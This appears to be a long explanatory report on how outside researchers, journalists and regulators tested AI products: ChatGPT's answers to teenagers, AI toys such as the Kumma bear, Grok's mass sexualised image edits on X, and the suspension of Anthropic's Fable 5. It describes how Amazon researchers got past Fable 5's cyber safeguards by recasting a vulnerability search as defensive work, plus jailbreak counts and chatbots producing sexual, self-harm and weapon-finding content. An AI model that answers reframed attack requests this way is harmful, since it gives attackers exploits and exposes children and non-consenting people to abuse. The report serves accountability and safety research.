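The newer model did worse on this test, but only by 11 answers. If these were two separate samples, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing their answers question by question could give much stronger evidence either way.

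GPT-4o's score fell from 53% to 43% between CCDH's two API tests, as large a change as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. New questions, different grading or OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o could each explain the drop. GPT-5 did no worse than the 53% CCDH published for GPT-4o in August, but Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) gives the August result as 43%, which makes GPT-5 look like a decline.

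MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that CCDH blamed OpenAI's change in training from refusals to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much of an answer as it can without causing harm. In one conversation, GPT-5 declined to write a realistic suicide note and then offered a fictional one for educational use. CCDH counted that as harmful, but a developer that trains its model to help within limits might score it as a success.

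OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested the API instead of ChatGPT, and had done so before the company updated the product in early October. The first point is fair, because an app can add filters and instructions that the API lacks. Most of the prompts in the August list also don't mention the user's age, so the API test could not measure any special treatment of teenagers.

The API doesn't necessarily give more harmful answers than the app. In August the app gave harmful answers to more of the prompts, although the researchers also pressed it when it refused. In September they tested GPT-5 in the app, using an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how they got harmful answers in two conversations and reported the 20 worst through OpenAI's form for European users. In two weeks they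 received one reply, which didn't identify the report it was answering. The September test doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that the problem wasn't limited to the API.

Results for the same model differ between tests. In November 2025 GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a standard set of safety benchmarks, the best of six models in a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Such benchmarks contain many plainly dangerous requests, whereas the danger in CCDH's questions often depends on who is asking. A larger study, which Intelligibberish's *Newer AI Models Are Becoming Less Safe, Not More* (2026) summarises, put 726 hostile prompts to four models, including GPT-4o, and then to their successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers. Some of the newer flagship models resisted attacks less well than the older ones, so CCDH's result is at least plausible.

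### Judges who are also campaigners

Alarming results help CCDH and PIRG raise money and press for laws. CCDH asks readers of its report *Fake Friend* for donations, and it used the GPT-5 result to call for action by European regulators. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund told supporters by email that a toymaker had stopped sales "as a direct result of our report".

Consumer groups' interest in the results is a reason to check their grading closely, since testers have the most discretion there. CCDH could have outside clinicians label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Developers have an interest too. OpenAI's evidence for its October update is a 65–80% drop in answers that fell short of its standards, reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company wrote those standards, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and used AI models to grade the safety tests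 it published alongside that figure.

Asking rival products the same questions makes a slanted question list less of a problem, because every product faces the same slant. CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violent attacks, for a report that CCDH published in March 2026. Eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their answers, ASIS International reports. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its answers. A critic can dispute any one of those rates, but slanted questions can't easily explain such a large difference between chatbots.

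### What OpenAI added for minors

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. In January 2026 the company said it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and automatically give children a more protected version. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, which has alerts about eating disorders and a setting that reduces sensitive content and can't be turned off by teenagers.

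Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, ran a much better retest than CCDH's. It had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that July and early August, and after the launch it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account, more than 4,000 prompts in all. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026 by its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, gives the product the institute's worst rating.

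Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reported for NPR that most of the safeguards had failed. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some protections got worse. After the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. When testers registered as adults and then said they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never switched them to the teen version over many days of testing.

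Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parental alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a short test using only new accounts would have wrongly suggested that the feature didn't work at all. But an alert that comes only after weeks of warning signs may be too late for a family.

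This comparison used the consumer product and had a proper baseline, so two of the main objections to CCDH's work don't apply to it. It can't fully isolate the effect of the new teen features, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks. The institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it rates, but says it keeps full editorial control.

### The bear called Kumma

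Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, bought four AI toys for PIRG and tested three, because the fourth couldn't stay online. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and whether the toys discouraged a child from leaving.

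In short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence. In long ones, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma, from the Singapore company FoloToy, discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researchers hadn't mentioned. It also said where to find knives, pills and matches. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and that August OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. But Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the researchers had switched it to a Mistral model.

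Murray and colleagues describe the answers as a sample and give no failure rates. They concede that a child would be unlikely to ask some of their questions. That matters less than it would for a chatbot sold to adults, because there is no reason for a toy for small children to discuss these subjects with anyone.

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, which aggregoctt reposted from Ars Technica. FoloToy took all its AI toys off sale. Gizmodo reported that they were back before the end of the month and that the company said it had carried out "a deep, company-wide internal safety audit". Futurism found that customers could now choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 to power the bear, so the suspension was apparently over. OpenAI had not disclosed the terms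 of the suspension.

PIRG retested Kumma that December and found that it no longer explained matches or sexual fetishes. A few weeks is a short time to judge a repair, and FoloToy knew exactly which questions had caused the trouble, so the evidence from a year later is better.

### The toys in late 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. FoloToy's Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). It had previously failed worst in long conversations, so FoloToy seems to have made a lasting repair.

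A plastic bunny from another company, Alilo, failed for the second year running. It again gave sexually explicit answers, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 test. The GoLabs AI Panda, new this year, listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

FoloToy had lost its supplier and stopped sales, while OpenAI had said only that it was investigating Alilo. The difference between the two toys is consistent with penalties leading to repairs, but two companies are too few to prove it.

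Consumer associations in Guangxi, Yunnan and Guizhou, China, ran a larger comparison, reported in *AI玩具比较试验，智能交互与未成年人保护成消费痛点* (顾, 2026). They bought 15 AI toys as ordinary customers. All 15 passed the physical safety tests, but seven were weak at recognising and blocking risky questions. After new national rules on human-like AI services took effect, only five of the toys gained some features for guardians through updates. The rules seem to have prompted these changes in products that no campaigner had singled out.

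American retailers acted faster. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by 21 November 2026 Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. Two days later, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that its sellers must obey the law. Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that by 3 December the company was removing many AI toys and imposing stricter checks on new ones.

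The campaign may not have been Amazon's only reason. California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s on 1 January, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a post on the toy blog toynews-online.biz.

### Why the toymaker faced consequences first

FoloToy depended on OpenAI, which could cut it off under a contract, without a court or a regulator. OpenAI gave up very little by suspending FoloToy, and it could present the suspension as enforcement of its child-safety rules. Yet OpenAI's own model had produced the sexual conversations. According to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), every app built on a model inherits that model's baseline safety. OpenAI punished the toymaker as if the failure were a customer's misuse, when it was partly a weakness in OpenAI's own product.

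The penalty was also easy to escape and had little effect on other toys. In March 2026, PIRG found that more than 20 toys ran on ChatGPT and that the big AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, had called the removal of one toy "far from a systemic fix", CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports.

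No supplier has that kind of power over OpenAI. The pressure on it came from the courts and a regulator, which move more slowly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT, sued the company. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children. OpenAI introduced parental controls that same month. Because it was also facing the lawsuit and the order, it's impossible to say how much CCDH's August study contributed to that decision.

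OpenAI also had a harder problem to fix than a toy maker, which can make a teddy bear refuse every question about sex or drugs without annoying its customers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of them adults with good reasons to ask about drug doses or eating disorders, and stricter refusals would block them too. OpenAI therefore tried to separate teenagers from other users, which works only if it can tell which users are teenagers.

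## Grok's image editing in 2026: a failed safeguard measured from outside

When the safeguards on Grok's image editing failed at the start of 2026, X users were sending it prompts in public, and Grok's account posted millions of pictures in reply. Outsiders could measure the failure by counting these public posts, without writing prompts of their own. CCDH had written its own questions for ChatGPT, so critics could dispute its choice of questions.

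### How the pictures spread

Grok's developer, then called xAI, also owned the social network X. Grok has an account on X, and users could tag it under someone's photo and ask it to edit the image. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's separate website. By December more and more users were asking the X account to undress people, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms.

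On 31 December Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in *The New York Times*, reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

Users could get Grok to put a woman in a bikini with a plain request and no jailbreak, so the safeguard was missing or switched off. Most of the people in the photos had not asked for the edits. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that tagged Grok and found that 95% were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post.

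### Counting public pictures

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gave AI Forensics' first figures. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images, unfiltered by subject, that Grok had posted since 25 December at the request of about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model then labelled each image with the clothing and apparent age and sex of anyone in it.

The headline figure was that 53% of the images showed someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, though the more detailed figures (55% of the 94% of images that showed a person) give about 52%. Women made up 81% of the people shown this way. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, so most of the subjects were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

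Another 2% of the images, or about 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger, whether or not they were sexualised. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, which is 0.15% of the sample.

Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions as the software. A sample that small can confirm a figure of 53% only to within about ten percentage points. AI Forensics described its collection as incomplete and made no claims about anything outside it, so readers can't simply use its percentages to calculate a total for all of X.

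Because the pictures were already public, the researchers never had to prompt for an image of a child, which could have been a crime. They could still come across illegal images, so AI Forensics kept the worst outputs private and passed suspected abuse material to French regulators and a French reporting hotline. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13, apparently made with xAI's image tool, Grok Imagine. Users of a dark-web forum had boasted of using the tool to make such images.

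The method records the pictures Grok made but not the requests it refused, so it can't measure the safeguard's failure rate. It also misses anything people made privately on Grok's website or app.

Outside measurement also depends on being able to collect posts, and the European Commission fined X in December 2025 for making that difficult. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on the same problem. *The New York Times* got its data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

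### From 20,000 pictures to three million

CCDH published the best-known estimate on 22 January. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Every image had the same chance of selection, so the share of sexualized images in the sample is a fair estimate of their share in the whole.

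The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. To scale a count up, divide it by the sample size and multiply by the total, which CCDH's results imply was about 4.62 million:

- all sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
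- those that appeared to show children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each sampled picture therefore represents about 231 on X. A different random sample would have given slightly different counts. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the sample size. For the 65% share, this is 0.7 percentage points either way, or about 31,000 images, so the total lies between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The figure for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

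Those margins cover only sampling error, and the labels are a bigger source of doubt. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's bikini picture would fit that definition, though he shared it himself. If a stricter reader took five of every hundred sampled images out of the sexualised count, the estimated total would fall by about 231,000, more than seven times the margin of error.

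Mislabelling could distort the count of children even more. CCDH used AI to help classify the images. If the AI wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other pictures, it would add about 20 false cases to the 101. However, a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. A person checking every flagged picture would catch most such mistakes.

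Some later accounts claimed more than the data supported. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may be distasteful but legal.

Two other counts help check the estimate. Conger and her colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to classify the picture as sexual or not, then reviewed a selection by hand. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes.

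| | Images posted | What counted | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | Not given | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec to 8 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% | 11,400 |

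The last two hourly rates are each total divided by the length of its period. The three rates are within a factor of two of each other, and the wider definition gives the higher number, as expected. If only women are counted, Bouchaud's share is about 43%, close to the 41% in *The New York Times*. The exact number of pictures is unknown, but an error large enough to change the conclusion is unlikely.

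### What X changed, and when

The first public responses did not change the product. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards" and promising an urgent fix. The chatbot may have written the post, so it isn't good evidence of what the company was doing. On 3 January Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content.

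Two restrictions followed:

| Restriction | What came just before it |
|---|---|
| 8–9 January: only paying users can make or edit images through Grok's X account | French investigation (2 January); Bouchaud's study (5 January); Oh's count and a *Wired* report on explicit images from Grok's website (7 January); the Internet Watch Foundation's finding and a European Commission order to keep documents about Grok (8 January) |
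| 14–15 January: nobody may ask the X account for real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok (12 January); California's attorney general opens an investigation (14 January) |

(Sources differ by a day on both restrictions, perhaps because of time zones.)

The first restriction did little to stop sexualised editing itself. Verified users had made 22% of the images before it and made virtually all of them afterwards, so AI Forensics accused X of making money from the problem without removing it. Still, if verified users had kept up their old pace, the restriction would have cut the volume by 78%, and Conger and her colleagues also found a significant drop. The restriction was incomplete, however. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*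 (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images.

AI Forensics reported that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, just before X announced the second restriction. X may have switched on a filter before announcing it, or the remaining paying users may have requested different kinds of images. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* (2026) concluded that even basic safeguards could reduce the abuse. It traced a substantial part of the abuse in posts from 7 January to a group of prolific accounts, which suggests that X could also have reduced the abuse considerably by suspending them.

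X was slower to remove old pictures. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on the site. A week later, *The New York Times* found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

### Tests after the restrictions

AI Forensics had measured Grok's public account before and after the changes. Reuters tested the private chatbot, where X's announced limits had much less effect, and published the results on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*.

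Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* recounts how nine reporters in Britain and the United States uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other to Grok. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Because the reporters used their own photos, they could test how Grok handled consent without exposing a stranger.

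| | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

The drop between rounds is weak evidence that xAI fixed the safeguard. A drop that large would occur by chance at least one time in ten, and the prompts may have differed. xAI answered Reuters' questions with the phrase "Legacy Media Lies" and did not explain what, if anything, it had changed.

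The 24 failed attempts are also hard to interpret because an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard or a fault was responsible. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or made a picture of a different, apparently invented person.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This comparison is more informative because it shows that a working safeguard was possible with existing technology and that Grok's competitors already had one.

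AI Forensics studied another 2,000 conversations with Grok outside the public feed. Most contained nudity or sexual activity, and some images showed people the researchers suspected were minors. On 20 January, AI Forensics reported that Grok could still produce sexualised images of real people.

Later reports don't clearly add a new test. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned that Grok was "still generating" such images, but it appears to have been repeating Reuters' result from the winter. The latest known counts for the private chatbot are therefore from January and can't show how well its safeguards worked at the end of the year.

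### What regulators and courts had decided

On 14 October 2026, Ofcom moved to the stage of deciding whether X broke its legal duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It had also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could see pornography on X. X changed its systems to block this, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

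Six days later Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X "has changed", according to the transcript in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He was citing the company as an early example of regulation changing behaviour in general, not assessing Grok.

The European Commission announced its own investigation of X on 26 January, under the Digital Services Act. It was still open when Vergnolle, a legal scholar, wrote about it on 3 December. The act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". AI Forensics adds that X acknowledged generative AI in general as a significant risk but did not name Grok.

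European law also treats Grok differently depending on where people use it. AI Forensics says the Digital Services Act covers X but not Grok's separate website and apps, so X could satisfy the Commission while the same pictures remained available elsewhere. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, but her argument concerns Grok's integration into X, and the Commission has yet to rule on it. A new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week her article appeared, and because it targets the tools, it may reach Grok's website and apps more easily.

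In the United States, the main pressure came from the states. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and 35 state attorneys general asked how it would prevent the abuse, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. Private lawsuits allege, but have not proven, that the company failed to install standard guardrails and trained Grok on child abuse material. The federal Take It Down Act may not help many of the women concerned, because it covers nudity and explicit sexual images, and many of the images Grok posted showed women in bikinis.

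### The lawsuit and the visa ban

X sued CCDH in 2023, claiming that the centre had broken the law by collecting posts for a study that showed a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the company. A court dismissed the case, but X's appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate, which also used posts on X.

On 23 December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on the centre's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. Saudi Gazette (2025) reports that it accused them of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the group "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex", according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Feds From Detaining Hate Speech Researcher*. He said their presence in the country could have serious adverse consequences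 for foreign policy, which is also a legal ground for deportation.

Ahmed is British but a permanent US resident, and his wife and child are US citizens. He sued on 24 December. Shortly after midnight, Judge Vernon Broderick barred officials from arresting or detaining him while the case continued, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

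The visa ban came a month before CCDH published its Grok study and a week before Musk's bikini picture, so the study can't have caused it. The government said it objected to CCDH's wider campaign for regulation. But because of the ban, CCDH's head was under the protection of a temporary court order against detention when the findings were released.

That protection became uncertain on 8 September 2026, when Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the lawsuit. She thought Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but concluded that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the order in force for five business days so that he could appeal.

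In a passage quoted in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026), Preska wrote that Rubio had justified deporting Ahmed for his advocacy as a defence of free expression "without a hint of irony". She didn't rule that the government was right. The centre asked her to extend Ahmed's protection. In July another federal judge had blocked the broader policy of deporting foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech, or denying them visas.

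A researcher whose account is suspended loses access to one product, but a foreign researcher who is deported could lose their home, and no safe harbor from a developer can prevent deportation.

### Whether research, the press or regulators moved X

CCDH's estimate and the one in *The New York Times* both appeared on 22 January, a week after the second of the two January restrictions, so they could not have prompted either. They may have influenced the Commission, which announced its investigation four days later, but it had already ordered X to preserve documents two weeks before the estimates appeared.

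Bouchaud's study appeared three or four days before X limited image editing to paying users, and newspapers reported its figures alongside Ofcom's statement that it had made "urgent contact" with the company. But French prosecutors had already opened their investigation at the request of two lawmakers, and the pictures were visible to anyone on X. The study showed that the pictures were common, which made it harder to dismiss them as a few bad examples. The available sources don't let us separate the study's effect on that first restriction from the effects of the press and the regulators.

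The case that regulators prompted the second restriction is much stronger. The restriction came within three days of Ofcom's investigation and two national blocks. X also promised further limits in places "where such content is illegal", and a company worried only about bad publicity would have had little reason to confine the limits to those places. The regulator's influence is even clearer in the change to age checks, because Ofcom found a specific fault and X then fixed it.

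X had a commercial reason not to act until it faced that kind of pressure. On 6 January its head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. When X acted, it focused on the public account, where researchers could count the pictures and regulators could see them. At the end of the month the private chatbot was still fulfilling two thirds of Reuters' requests.

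## Claude Fable 5: a reported flaw, a government order and a new safeguard

X restricted Grok only after millions of pictures had appeared in public and several governments had stepped in. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models about a day after Amazon's chief executive told officials about a flaw in one of them. Few people outside the companies and the government had read the report on the flaw, so the argument over its severity is based on a handful of accounts.

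### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company had said that its Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, and it relied on Fable 5's safeguards to justify selling one to the public. Anthropic reports that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards.

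Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the cyber safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios (2026), in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, describes a more deliberate disclosure, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

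Accounts conflict about what happened on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a threat. Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which gave no details of the security concern. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

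The order required government approval before any foreign national could use the models. It applied even inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick was using powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems.

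Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who runs the security firm Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers asked for ordinary defensive work on the same code. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

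Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass. People who defend software have to find bugs, fix them and check the fixes, and she thought the model was helping them do that.

Anthropic's account is a little more serious. Anthropic says the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack the repair should stop.

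Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained would be of little use to an attacker, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. The code contained known or planted flaws, and a model that will find easy flaws when asked in a certain way might find hard ones too. Testing this would require using the same technique on software whose flaws weaker models miss. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

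The exploit demonstration also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own rules. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list allows some searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find, because defenders need that, but makes no such exception for exploits. It classes exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should refuse until the company can better identify legitimate users. Yet Anthropic described the reported bypass as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

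Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising. But Anthropic chose her, and she already had firm views on export controls, having spent years renegotiating an international agreement whose 2013 wording accidentally restricted ordinary security work. That June she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Other security professionals signed an open letter against the order without having seen the report, so their support does little to confirm her reading of the evidence.

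### The government's reasons

The government gave its reasons mainly in remarks to reporters and posts by David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. Its case is stronger than it appears from Anthropic's statement.

Officials said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. They also thought the model behind the safeguards was uniquely dangerous. One official told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did should go through the administration first. This view accepted Anthropic's own description of Mythos as too dangerous for the public.

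Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reports. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it.

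That complaint has some merit. If a model is fit for sale only because of its safeguards, it is reasonable to ask for a short pause while someone checks a credible report. But the government allowed only 90 minutes. Anthropic's earlier quick repairs took 30 to 40 minutes to train and could take days to release, so withdrawing the model was the only realistic way to meet the deadline.

Trust had broken down before the Amazon report. Herrera and Nolan cite *The Washington Post*'s account of a dispute over who could use Mythos. The government approved a list of 111 organisations from Anthropic, which later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms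 firm when the government asked.

If access to Mythos was the deeper worry, the Amazon report prompted the order but wasn't the main reason for it. A better filter on Fable 5 would not address that worry, because organisations with Mythos 5 already use a less guarded version.

The administration also had a political quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. That history makes it harder to see the order as a purely technical judgement, though it doesn't prove that the security concern was insincere.

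CNAS notes that the British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and that Washington issued no such order. That was a broader failure than the one reported in Fable 5. An official could answer that GPT-5.5 was a less dangerous model. Anthropic could reply that Fable 5, in Amazon's tests, had done nothing GPT-5.5 couldn't do. The government was judging what Fable 5 could do without its safeguard, while Anthropic was judging what the model had done despite it. Neither had shown how much more the model would do if someone exploited the same flaw further.

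### The new classifier and what 99% measures

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, in order to get the model back on sale. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered inadequate on 12 June.

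Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% comes from. Even a tester who saw no failures would need about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%.

A larger sample would make that figure more precise, but it wouldn't show how well Fable 5 resists new techniques. Anthropic built the classifier to recognise Amazon's technique and tested it on that technique, so it could get a perfect result and still miss a different one.

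Counts of old jailbreaks have the same limit. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 before the suspension cut testing short.

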